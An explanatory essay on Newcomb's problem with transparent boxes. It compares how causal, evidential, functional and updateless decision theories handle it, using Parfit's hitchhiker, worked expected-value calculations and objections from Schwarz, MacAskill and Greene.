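# Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and acausal influence over another player

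## The problem with both boxes visible

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she believes and wants. The agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes (two-boxing) or only box B (one-boxing). A predictor that was right about 99 percent of such choices in the past has already forecast hers. It put the million in box B if it expected her to take only that box, and left box B empty if it expected her to take both. Nothing she does now can move money into or out of the box.

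In one variant, box B is transparent too. The agent sees the million and knows that the predictor put the money there because it expected her to leave the thousand. She has to decide whether to take the thousand as well.

### Where the problem comes from

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the original problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article that made it famous. He reported that almost everyone he tried it on found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly over what the answer was. Philosophers still disagree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39 percent favoured taking both boxes and 31 percent taking one.

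One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes only B leaves with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who takes both boxes leaves with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the contents of B are already fixed, and that whether B is full or empty, the two boxes together hold a thousand dollars more than B alone.

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes a retelling of the story without boxes by James Joyce, who defends two-boxing. On Monday, a rich and brilliant psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He explains that on Friday he predicted whether you would take it, and that he paid a million dollars into your account if he thought you would refuse. In this version, one-boxing means turning down a thousand dollars in the hope that your refusal is a sign that he paid you the million three days ago.

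Greene turns Joyce's story into the transparent-box problem by having the psychologist tell you, before you answer, whether the million is in your account. If it is, the million is yours, and you only have to decide whether to take the bill in his hand.

The idea is nearly as old as the academic debate. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) had the subject first take the contents of the opaque box and learn what they were, then choose whether to take the thousand. The version with two transparent boxes is usually attributed to Gary Drescher, who discussed it in *Good and Real* (2006). In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) credit it to him and adopt his careful account of what the predictor predicts.

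The word "transparent" can mislead in this literature. As Greene warns, Derek Parfit, David Gauthier and John Broome all use it to describe an agent whose choices other people can predict. In the transparent-box problem it describes the boxes, though the problem also requires a predictable agent.

### What the predictor predicts

In the original problem, the predictor fills box B if and only if the agent will take only B. This rule works when B is opaque. If the agent can see inside B, her choice may depend on what she sees, and the predictor may then be unable to follow the rule.

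A contrary agent might take both boxes if B were full and only B if it were empty. If the predictor fills B, she takes both, so it should have left B empty. If it leaves B empty, she takes only B, so it should have filled it. The predictor can know exactly how she is disposed to behave and still fail. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add that the problem does not come from backward causation. Even a purely statistical claim, that B is full in 99 percent of the cases where agents take only B and empty in 99 percent of the cases where they take both, is false of agents like her.

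In decision theory, a policy is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. An agent facing an opaque box has two policies, because she sees the same thing whether the box is full or empty. If she can see inside, she has four, as *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out. The table pairs each of the four with two rules that the predictor might try to follow, assuming it predicts her correctly.

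| If B is full, she takes | If B is empty, she takes | Fill B if and only if she ends up taking only B | Fill B if and only if she would take only B on seeing it full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | Only B | Predictor fills B | Predictor fills B; she gets $1,000,000 |
| Both | Both | Predictor leaves B empty | Predictor leaves B empty; she gets $1,000 |
| Only B | Both | Filling B and leaving it empty both fit the rule | Predictor fills B; she gets $1,000,000 |
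| Both | Only B | Neither fits the rule | Predictor leaves B empty; she gets nothing |

MacDermott and colleagues describe two solutions. Christopher Meacham kept the simpler rule and stipulated that no agent follows the contrary policy. Drescher changed the rule, and Yudkowsky and Soares use his version: **the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only B upon seeing that B is full.** This is the better solution because it works for every agent. The contrary agent would take both boxes on seeing a full B, so B stays empty. What she does on seeing the empty box doesn't affect whether the prediction was right. The new rule also determines whether to fill B for an agent who would take only B if it were full and both boxes if it were empty, which the simpler rule leaves open.

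The prediction concerns what the agent would do if she saw the million in box B, which may never happen. Someone who finds B empty may insist that she would have left the thousand had she seen the million, but nothing she does now can prove her right or wrong. Observers who watch people choose can therefore check the predictor's accuracy only for those who found B full.

The predictor is 99 percent accurate rather than infallible because an infallible one would create two problems. First, an agent who saw a full box B and considered taking both boxes would be considering something the story rules out. She would have to conclude that she was unable to reach for box A or that her eyes were deceiving her, and the discussion would shift to fate and free will. Second, a theory that judges an act by what it would be evidence of can't evaluate an act that has no chance of occurring. A small error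 rate avoids both problems. She can take both boxes, and if she does, the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes. Nozick took the same precaution in 1969, when he described the predictor as almost certain to be correct. The case is still interesting when the predictor is slightly fallible. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that errors weaken the connection between the prediction and the act but don't eliminate it.

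### Three theories of choice

Most of the argument about the boxes is an argument between three theories.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. In Newcomb's original problem, the only effect of taking box A on an agent's wealth is to add a thousand dollars, so an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes.

According to *evidential decision theory* (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news, given everything one already knows. While B is closed, learning that one was about to take only B would be very good news, because people who do that nearly always find a million inside. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes only B, and she can do so while agreeing that her choice will not put any money there.

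Yudkowsky and Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose *functional decision theory* (FDT). They treat a decision as the output of a procedure, a fixed way of getting from beliefs and goals to an act. The agent should choose as if she were setting that output wherever the procedure runs and wherever someone accurately predicts it. A good predictor must somehow have worked out what her procedure yields. So when she imagines taking only B, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw this and filled the box. When she imagines taking both, she imagines that the predictor left B empty. She prefers the first outcome, so she takes only B.

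Evidential and functional decision theorists thus agree while box B is closed, but they disagree once the agent can see the million. Since she already knows what is in B, taking only that box gives her no further evidence about its contents. The evidential decision theorist therefore takes both boxes, as the causal decision theorist does, while the functional decision theorist still takes only B and leaves the thousand.

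FDT differs from the others here because of a feature called updatelessness. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best given her beliefs before an observation, then follows it after the observation. She still uses what she sees, since her policy can assign one act to a full box and another to an empty one, and she has to look to know which applies. But she does not treat the fact that the box is full as a reason to switch to a different policy.

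MacDermott and colleagues break this into two steps, both of which are necessary. The agent has to evaluate whole policies instead of single acts, and she has to do so without assuming what she has just observed. If she compares policies but takes the full box for granted, she will still find it best to take the thousand as well. They also show that adding updatelessness to either CDT or EDT yields one-boxing with both boxes visible. The transparent-box problem is therefore about whether an agent should update on what she has seen before evaluating her options, rather than about the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.

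FDT has slightly different forms. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly describe an agent who selects an act for the situation in front of her, but say in a footnote that they would prefer her to select a policy. They expect the difference to matter only in certain multi-agent problems.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Leaving a thousand dollars in a box seems perverse to many people. A story that goes back to Parfit has the same structure but tends to produce the opposite reaction.

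In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver pulls up. He will take her into the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive and give it to him. He can't make her pay once they are there, but he can tell whether people are lying with 99 percent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Suppose he believed her and she is now safely in the city. Should she pay?

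Under CDT she should not pay, since the ride is over and paying gains her nothing. EDT leads to the same answer, because she already knows she is safe and losing a thousand dollars would be bad news. But an agent who follows either theory and can foresee how she will reason at the cash machine cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver, who can see this in her face, drives on without her.

The two problems match item by item.

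| Parfit's hitchhiker | The transparent boxes |
|---|---|
| The driver, who reads faces | The predictor |
| Rescue, worth $1,000,000 to her | The $1,000,000 in box B |
| The $1,000 fare | The $1,000 in box A |
| Finding herself in the city | Seeing that box B is full |
| Paying the driver | Taking only box B |
| Keeping the fare | Taking both boxes |
| Dying in the desert | Finding box B empty |
| He gives her the ride if and only if he predicts that she will pay once in the city | It fills B if and only if it predicts that she will take only B on seeing it full |

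The two problems differ slightly, because an agent who finds box B empty still has a choice to make, while a hitchhiker whom the driver leaves behind has none. The hitchhiker problem therefore has no counterpart to the contrary agent, since nobody can refuse to pay if rescued and pay if abandoned. This makes the hitchhiker problem simpler, but it does not affect the choice that matters, which each agent faces after she has received the large benefit.

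Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares report that paying seems rational to many people, and that two-boxing is the most common view about the transparent boxes, but they give no survey figures for either claim. Greene notes that one-boxing here has many defenders in fields related to artificial intelligence, and that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius has called such people "insane".

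The mismatch matters because verdicts about rational choice are supposed to depend on what an agent believes, what she can do and what she stands to gain, and the two stories are the same in all these respects. Anyone who would pay in the hitchhiker story but take both boxes in the other has to revise a verdict or identify a relevant difference. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two sources for the clash. One story makes the money left in a box vivid, while the other does the same for death in the desert. The hitchhiker who keeps her fare also betrays someone who saved her life, whereas people feel little loyalty to a predictor. The two writers conclude that intuitions so easily changed by how a story is told deserve little trust.

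That conclusion weakens the feeling that one must obviously take both boxes, and equally the feeling that one must obviously pay. A determined two-boxer can attribute the second feeling entirely to morality, since the hitchhiker gave her word and owes the money. On this view, without the promise and the gratitude, an agent who cares only about her own gain has no more reason to pay than to leave cash in a box. This position is consistent, and the comparison alone cannot refute it. But its defenders have to accept that a purely self-interested agent who reasons as they recommend, and whose face shows it, will usually die in the desert, even though she would gladly have spent a thousand dollars to be rescued.

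The driver also differs from the predictor in wanting something. Still, by the time the hitchhiker reaches the cash machine, his decision to stop for her is as much in the past as the filling of the box. If she pays because that decision depended on what she would do now, she is treating her choice as influencing an event it does not cause. Writers on decision theory call this acausal influence, and if it exists, there is no obvious reason it should be limited to Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker's. A lender decides whether to trust a borrower by guessing what the borrower will do later, and a blackmailer picks a victim in much the same way. If one should leave the thousand dollars, should one also act to influence what other people have already decided?

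## What each theory computes after seeing the money

Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists all maximise expected utility. For each available act, they multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability if the agent performs that act, add up the products, and pick the act with the largest total. They disagree about the probabilities. To work out what would happen if she took both boxes, the agent has to imagine a world in which she takes them and decide what else in that world differs from the one she believes she is in.

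In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) writes that an evidential agent changes a great deal about the world when imagining the result of an action, a causal agent changes as little as possible, and a functional agent falls somewhere in between. That ordering fits Newcomb's original problem but fails once the agent can see the million. The functional agent then makes the largest change, because she imagines that the full box in front of her is probably empty.

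### Conditioning on a full box

Yudkowsky and Soares write *V* for the value of the outcome in dollars, Obs for what the agent observes and Act for what she does. E(*V* | …) is the expected value of *V* given whatever stands after the bar. An agent who observes *x* then chooses the act *a* that maximises one of these quantities:

- EDT: E(*V* | Obs = *x*, Act = *a*)
- CDT: E(*V* | Obs = *x*, do(Act = *a*))

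The two rules differ only in the "do" operator, which Judea Pearl introduced to represent interventions. Conditioning on an act means treating it as a newly learned fact and revising every belief it bears on, including beliefs about what led to it. Applying "do" treats the act as set by an intervention, so only beliefs about the act and its effects change.

While B is closed, the rules give different answers. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever way the agent is disposed to choose. The evidential agent values taking only B at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The causal agent holds the probability that B is full fixed whatever she does, so she values taking both at exactly $1,000 more than taking only B.

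Now make B transparent and let her see the million. Both agents put "B is full" in the place of *x*, and both get the same two numbers:

- taking both boxes: $1,001,000
- taking only B: $1,000,000

The predictor's accuracy no longer affects the comparison, so these two figures would be the same even if the predictor erred only once in a billion games.

The causal agent reasons much as she did before and takes both boxes. The evidential agent now takes both too, and MacDermott and colleagues explain why. When B is closed, her choice is evidence about the rule she follows in making decisions, which is evidence about what the predictor forecast, and so about what is in the box and whether she will be rich. Seeing the money *screens off* this correlation, meaning that her choice is no longer evidence about whether B is full, given what she sees. Taking both boxes would still tell her that the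 predictor had made one of its rare mistakes, but the mistake is in her favour and learning of it doesn't reduce her winnings. The only remaining connection between her choice and her wealth is the thousand dollars in box A, which she gets by taking both.

A predictor can follow this reasoning too, so it expects an evidential agent to take both boxes when she sees that B is full, and it usually leaves B empty. Her expected winnings are $990,000 if B is closed and $11,000 if it is open.

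The one exception is an evidential agent who is already certain that she will leave the thousand. She cannot evaluate taking it, so she leaves it. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this case by assuming that she gives two-boxing some chance.

### What FDT changes

Yudkowsky and Soares's rule for FDT, slightly abbreviated, is to choose the act *a* that maximises

- FDT: E(*V* | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*))

Here FDT(*x*) is the output of the agent's decision procedure when she observes *x*. In the published formula, the procedure also takes as inputs her beliefs and a graph of what depends on what.

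Functional decision theory differs from CDT in what the agent intervenes on. A causal agent intervenes on a physical event, the movement of her hand towards one box or two, whereas a functional agent intervenes on a mathematical fact, the output of her decision procedure for a certain input. In the functional agent's calculation, changing that output changes both her act and the predictor's forecast.

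The rule also changes how the agent uses an observation. A causal agent who sees a full box conditions on the box being full. A functional agent uses the observation to choose which variable to set, in this case FDT(full) rather than FDT(empty), and no longer conditions on "Obs = *x*".

In the transparent-box problem, the forecast depends on FDT(full), because the predictor wants to know what she would do on seeing the million. The forecast determines whether she sees B full or empty, and so whether FDT(full) or FDT(empty) governs her act. Suppose she sets FDT(full) to "take both". The predictor almost certainly foresees this and leaves B empty, so she acts on FDT(empty) instead. In most of the cases she is imagining, her current reasoning occurs only in the predictor's model of her, and she never acts on it. If she sets FDT(full) to "take only B", the predictor almost certainly fills the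 box, and she takes only B and keeps the million.

So she can be sure that B is full and still calculate as if taking both boxes would probably have meant that B was empty. The meaning of this supposition is disputed. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to compute probabilities on the assumption that a function's output differs from its actual output. They construct the graph for the box problem by hand.

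Of the two changes, the treatment of the observation does the work here. MacDermott and colleagues describe an "updateful" version of FDT, in which the agent still intervenes on a logical fact but also conditions on what she sees. She takes only B when it is closed and both boxes when it is open. (Yudkowsky and Soares's own expression for the transparent boxes includes "Obs = full", apparently by a slip. The sums they go on to compute leave it out, and with it in, their agent would take both boxes.)

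An updateless causal agent doesn't need to intervene on a logical fact in this problem. She can imagine setting her own decision rule, an ordinary physical fact about her, before the predictor examines it. MacDermott and colleagues show where the logical intervention matters with a prisoner's dilemma between two players who run identical source code. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The updateless causal agent defects because physically changing her own rule would leave her twin's unchanged. The functional agent cooperates because she intervenes on the output of the code they share.

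### The value of each policy

Since the functional agent doesn't take the full box for granted, her sums have to cover the games in which the predictor errs. Assume that she takes both boxes whenever B is empty, as there is then nothing in B to hope for. Her two policies for a full box are worth:

- take only B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = **$990,010**
- take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = **$11,000**

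The papers contain misprints in these sums. Yudkowsky and Soares print "$110,00" in the second sum instead of $10,010, the product of 0.01 and $1,001,000. MacDermott and colleagues give the correct total of $11,000, but their sum omits the $1,000 in box A when box B is full.

The assumption about the empty box hardly matters. If she takes both boxes when B is empty with probability *r*, the policies are worth $990,000 + $10*r* and $10,010 + $990*r*, a gap of at least $979,010.

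If the predictor assesses 1,000 people who would leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box, 990 of them find B full and go home with $1,000,000 each, while ten find it empty and go home with $1,000 each. If it assesses another 1,000 who would take the $1,000, ten find B full and go home with $1,001,000 each, while 990 find it empty and go home with $1,000 each. Among those who see a full box, the takers end up $1,000 richer than the leavers, but among everyone assessed, the leavers end up $979,010 richer on average.

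MacDermott and colleagues connect each theory to the data that would support its estimates. An evidential agent could watch similar people in her situation and record what they did and what they won. A causal agent would want an experiment that assigned acts at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee. Both would look only at people who see a full box, and both would find the $1,000 advantage. An updateless causal agent would want an experiment that assigned decision rules at random before the predictor made its forecast, and would find the $979,010 advantage. All three could agree on every figure and still dispute whether the larger advantage gives someone who already sees the million a reason to leave the thousand.

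### How accurate the predictor has to be

Let *p* be the predictor's accuracy, *M* the million and *K* the thousand. An agent who takes both boxes whenever B is empty can expect:

- if she takes only B when it is full: *pM* + (1 − *p*)*K*
- if she takes both when it is full: (1 − *p*)(*M* + *K*) + *pK*, which simplifies to (1 − *p*)*M* + *K*

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (2*p* − 1)*M* − *pK*. This is positive when *p*(2*M* − *K*) is greater than *M*, so the policy of leaving the thousand is worth more whenever

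***p* > *M* / (2*M* − *K*)**

With prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the accuracy threshold is 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 50.03 percent, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss.

With B closed, the same method gives the evidential agent a threshold of (*M* + *K*) / 2*M*, or 50.05 percent. The required accuracy is slightly lower in the transparent version because a one-boxer whom the predictor misjudges can see that B is empty and take the thousand.

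The threshold is low because the million is a thousand times the $1,000 in box A. If box A held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than two thirds of the time. At $900,000 the threshold would be about 91 percent, and at a full million no predictor could be accurate enough.

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same threshold. If death in the desert is worth zero, rescue is worth *M* and the fare is *K*, someone disposed to pay can expect *p*(*M* − *K*), and someone disposed not to pay can expect (1 − *p*)*M*. At 99 percent accuracy, that is $989,010 against $10,000. Each figure is $1,000 lower than its counterpart for the boxes because the hitchhiker has no equivalent of box A, so the difference is again $979,010.

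The derivation requires the predictor to treat people who would leave the thousand differently from people who would take it, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If 99 percent of people would leave the thousand, a predictor can be right 99 percent of the time by forecasting that everyone will. It then fills B for everyone, so those who take both boxes get $1,001,000 and the rest get $1,000,000. Let *f* be the probability that B is full for an agent who would leave the thousand, and *g* the probability for one who would take it. Leaving is the better policy when *f* − *g* is greater than *fK*/*M*. With these stakes, a difference of more than a tenth of a percentage point is always enough. If a predictor filled B for 99 percent of leavers and 98 percent of takers, it would barely distinguish the two groups, but the policy of leaving the thousand would still be worth $9,010 more on average.

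### If the prediction concerns an empty box

So far, the prediction has been about the same choice the agent faces after seeing the box. The two choices can differ if the rule is changed so that the predictor fills B if and only if it expects her to take only B on seeing it *empty*. The table gives the expected value of each of her four policies under the usual rule and this one, both with 99 percent accuracy.

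| If B is full, she takes | If B is empty, she takes | Predictor forecasts what she does on seeing B full | Predictor forecasts what she does on seeing B empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | Only B | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Only B | Both | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Both | Both | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Both | Only B | $10,010 | $990,990 |

The contrary agent, who had the worst policy under the usual rule, now has the best one. In 99 games out of 100, the predictor correctly predicts that she would turn down the thousand if B were empty, so it fills B, and she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. In the remaining game she finds B empty, takes only B and gets nothing. Her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990.

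The million is in front of her because of what she would have done if she had seen the box empty. If she leaves the thousand only when she sees the million, her policy is worth $10,990, slightly less than an ordinary two-boxer's.

A functional agent finds the best policy even if she evaluates one act at a time. On seeing a full box, she asks what would change if FDT(full) were different. The predictor never forecast that output, so changing it would affect only whether she gets the thousand in A, and she takes both boxes. On seeing an empty box, she asks about FDT(empty), which the predictor did forecast. Setting it to "take only B" makes B almost certainly full in her calculation, so she leaves the thousand in A and takes only the empty box. Each answer is best whatever she would do in the other situation, so she doesn't need to consider the policy as a whole. Causal and evidential agents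 take both boxes either way and can expect $11,000.

### Timeless, functional and updateless theories

Two older theories are related to FDT. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky added computations to decision theorists' causal graphs and represented the decision-maker as one of those computations. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, the agent weighs each outcome by the probability that it would occur if "this computation" yielded a given act, conditional on the rest of the universe.

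Timeless agents condition on what they observe, but they hold fixed only facts that do not depend on their own computation, and the contents of B do depend on it. An agent who sees a full B and trusts the predictor still concludes that B would have been empty if she were going to take both boxes, so she takes only B. The same reasoning leads her to the $990,990 policy in the variant. The updateful version of FDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe takes both boxes in the usual problem because its user holds fixed that B is full when she imagines choosing differently.

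The timeless approach gives a different answer when the agent observes something that her computation could not have affected. Dai (2009), who introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, works through a case called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks her for the $100. On tails, it gives her $10,000 if it expects that she would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. A timeless agent takes this as given and keeps her money. An updateless agent considers both ways the coin could have landed. With a reliable predictor, paying leaves her with an average of $5,050 and refusing leaves her with $100, so she pays. A functional agent also pays, because she does not condition on heads either.

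Dai later revised UDT, and *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) gives the formulas for both versions. Under UDT1, the agent receives an input and picks the output with the highest expected utility for that input. Under UDT1.1, she chooses the best mapping from inputs to outputs without looking at any input, then applies it to the input she receives.

UDT1 and UDT1.1 yield the same acts for the transparent boxes and for the variant, but they can differ when the best response to one observation depends on the response to another. Suppose an agent wakes in a room that is either red or blue and has to press button A or button B. A predictor has forecast which button she would press in a room of the other colour, and pays her $100 if she presses a different one now. A UDT1 agent in a red room can't tell which button is better until she knows what she would press in a blue room,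 and that choice depends in turn on what she would press in a red one. If her reasoning treats the colours alike, she presses the same button in both and wins nothing. A UDT1.1 agent compares the four mappings from colours to buttons, picks one that assigns a different button to each colour, and wins the $100.

Sources disagree on whether FDT includes this revision. LessWrong's entry on UDT (2024) lists the revision as a difference between the theories, with FDT lacking it, although Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer selecting policies. The entry also quotes Soares on a disagreement over method. Functional decision theorists imagine a different output by intervening on a graph, as Pearl does for causes. Soares recalls that Dai hopes instead to condition on the output, as an evidential agent conditions on an act, using probabilities that allow for uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

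## Whether it is rational to leave the thousand dollars

One-boxers and two-boxers agree that a policy of leaving the thousand is worth $979,010 more than a policy of taking it, and that an agent who already sees the million loses $1,000 by following that policy. They disagree about which figure she should base her decision on.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer three arguments for leaving the thousand dollars. The first appeals to what an agent would commit to doing before the prediction, the second to what she would pay not to see, and the third to how rich she can expect to become. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) quotes a passage in which they say that the third argument gives the other two their force.

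### Binding oneself before the prediction

Suppose the agent hears about the game before the predictor has examined her, and someone offers to sell her a device that will stop her from taking the thousand. If she follows CDT, she should be willing to pay up to $979,010 for it, because at this stage the device would cause the predictor to expect restraint. Once she sees the million, she would pay up to $1,000 to get rid of the device. One-boxers think she was right the first time. Their argument runs:

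1. Before the prediction, an agent who can bind herself to leave the thousand should do so.
2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to perform that act when the time comes, with or without the bond.
3. So an agent who sees the million should leave the thousand.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls the advice to bind oneself uncontroversial, and hardly anyone disputes it. Philosophers disagree about whether an act is rational because it would have been rational to bind oneself to it. Yudkowsky and Soares, whom Greene quotes, call precommitment "inelegant, expensive, and impractical", since it takes foresight and may take money. Their agents get the same benefit without precommitting, by acting as they would ideally have committed themselves to act. Topper adds that it is strange for a rational agent to have to pay to have fewer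 options.

Schwarz answers that binding oneself to leave the thousand dollars is different from deciding to leave it. An agent who binds herself turns her later self into an automaton that executes a plan, so she leaves the thousand dollars without deciding to. Being unable to take the money can be worth a fortune, but an agent who turns out to be able to take it should still do so.

Some two-boxers go further and blame the agent's poverty on her inability to bind herself to a choice in advance. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves. Christopher Meacham objected, as Greene reports, that a decision problem is partly defined by the acts available in it, so a problem in which the agent can bind herself is a different problem. I think this objection also applies to one-boxers, because they infer what she should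 do when she can't bind herself from what she should do if she could.

In most versions of the story, the player hears about the prediction only after the predictor has made it, so she has no chance to commit to one-boxing beforehand. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn therefore recommends committing now to one-boxing in any Newcomb problem one may ever face. Whether that commitment would benefit someone depends on what other problems they will face, and Schwarz describes a case that makes this awkward for one-boxers.

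### Paying for a blindfold

Suppose an evidential decision theorist is about to enter the room with the open boxes, and a bystander offers to sell her a blindfold. The predictor has already predicted whether she will wear it, and has filled B if it expects her to take only that box. Buying the blindfold would be strong evidence that B is full, because she would take only B while wearing it. The table gives average winnings with a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time.

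| Theory she follows | B hidden | B visible | Gain from seeing inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $11,000 | $11,000 | $0 |
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | −$979,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $990,010 | $10 |

One-boxers draw the following argument from the middle row:

1. An agent who uses information well has no reason to pay to avoid accurate information that she could simply ignore.
2. The evidential decision theorist would pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing what is in box B.
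3. So she uses that information badly, and should leave the thousand on seeing the million, as she would have done without seeing it.

The obvious objection is that knowledge can hurt even someone who reasons perfectly, if other people react to her having it. A kidnap victim is in more danger if she has seen her captor's face. But she can't protect herself by deciding to ignore what she saw, since the captor has no reason to trust her. The predictor cares only about what the agent would do with the information, so the agent could avoid the harm by ignoring it. She loses the million because of how she herself would respond to a full box, though a two-boxer will insist that the response is correct and the loss is bad luck.

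The argument also does not count against CDT, since a causal decision theorist takes both boxes with or without a blindfold and would pay nothing for one. Greene connects the point to a principle that Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve defend: if you can infer that you would regard one option as best whatever you learned, you should choose it now. The evidential decision theorist violates this principle because she knows she would take both boxes whether she saw B full or empty, yet she takes only B while it is closed. She could become consistent by always taking one box or always taking two. The blindfold argument is therefore a good reason to doubt her combination of answers, but not to prefer one-boxing.

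### "Why ain'cha rich?"

David Lewis, who was himself a two-boxer, used this question as the title of a 1981 article. In Newcomb's original problem, evidential decision theorists put it to causal ones. When both boxes are visible, both groups tend to end up poor, and a one-boxer can put it to either:

1. Agents who would leave the thousand end up richer on average than agents who would take it, even when they have the same beliefs and abilities.
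2. If we expect the followers of one theory to end up richer than the followers of another, we have a reason to favour their theory.
3. So we have a reason to favour a theory whose followers leave the thousand.

Greene takes the middle principle from Meacham, who claims only that it gives a prima facie reason. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that, whatever theory we hold, we would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. They add that it would be odd to have to hide decision theory textbooks from her in case she became rational and did worse.

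MacAskill replies that his hopes for a daughter would depend on what he knew. If long-dead predictors had filled the boxes and he could see the contents but she could not, he would hope that she followed CDT. In the transparent-box problem, the daughter can see the contents too. A parent would want her to be a one-boxer when choosing her theory at birth, but would want her to take both boxes when standing beside her in front of the million. The appeal to parental love therefore supports different answers depending on when we ask the parent.

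Greene disagrees with a familiar defence of two-boxing, that the predictor rewards irrationality and so irrational people unsurprisingly get rich. The predictor rewards people it expects to one-box, whatever their reasons and whether or not they are rational. Two-boxers should therefore accept that rational agents end up worse off in this problem, and should not blame the predictor.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), disputes how one-boxers measure success. Among people who see the same thing in the box, those who follow CDT always do at least as well as everyone else. One-boxers do better only if we also count their greater chance of seeing a million. A commenter replied that the situations in which CDT wins are rarer than those in which FDT wins, so FDT does better overall. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better as a population. He still thought it a better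 test to compare how people do in the situations they face, however they came to face them, but admitted that he could not prove this.

That admission seems right to me, and it applies to both sides. Comparing everyone the predictor has assessed already allows the agent's disposition to count, while comparing only people who see the same boxes already holds the prediction fixed. The argument from success can't settle which comparison matters, because anyone who makes it has already chosen one.

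### Newcomb's Revenge

Even if we judge people by how rich they become over a lifetime, one-boxers may not win. In Schwarz's case *Newcomb's Revenge*, an agent faces a visible $1,000 and a closed box, and may take the closed box or both. A demon has predicted what she would do in *Newcomb's original problem*. It left the closed box empty if it predicted that she would one-box there, and put in a million dollars if it predicted that she would two-box.

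Everyone, including followers of FDT, should take both boxes in this game because the demon made no prediction about it. If the demon makes no mistake, a habitual one-boxer gets $1,000 and a habitual two-boxer gets $1,001,000.

Give the demon the same 99 percent accuracy as the predictor, and the two games almost cancel out:

| | Newcomb's original problem | Newcomb's Revenge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
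| One-boxer in the original problem | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxer in the original problem | $11,000 | $991,000 | $1,002,000 |

Someone who expects to play each game once should therefore want to be a two-boxer, though the advantage is only $1,000. An updateless agent could reach the same conclusion by choosing one policy for every problem she might face, which answers the charge that she must do badly. But she would then one-box in the original problem only if she thought it at least slightly more common than the Revenge, and she could be wrong about that.

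Yudkowsky and Soares could reply differently, since they claim superiority only for "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. The Revenge seems to fail this test because the demon pays for behaviour in some other dilemma. Schwarz sees no difference between the two demons, since one gives a million to people with a one-boxing disposition, the other gives it to people with a two-boxing disposition, and each ignores everything else about them.

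The word "depends" is ambiguous. An evidential decision theorist will understand it as correlation, and by that standard her theory often does best. Schwarz observes that a causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's original problem unfair, because the outcome depends on what is already in a box she does not control. Yudkowsky and Soares mean dependence on the output of a decision procedure, which is what is in dispute. MacAskill points out that they also admit they have no precise definition of the class of fair problems.

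Greene proposes a more neutral condition, under which we should set aside problems where the reward depends on which theory someone follows rather than on what she does or would do. If a demon kills everyone who uses CDT, that is no more a fault in CDT than poisoning the patients in a drug trial is a fault in the drug. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor considers only whether someone will one-box. The Revenge also meets it, which is a problem for one-boxers.

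In another of Schwarz's cases, *Procreation*, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If he supposes that FDT recommends childlessness, he must suppose that his father probably had no children, in which case he himself would probably not exist. So a man who follows FDT has children and is miserable, while one who follows CDT stays childless and happy. A commenter answered that a family of FDT agents is at least more likely to exist. That is true, but the man already exists, so the answer will persuade only people who would leave the thousand anyway.

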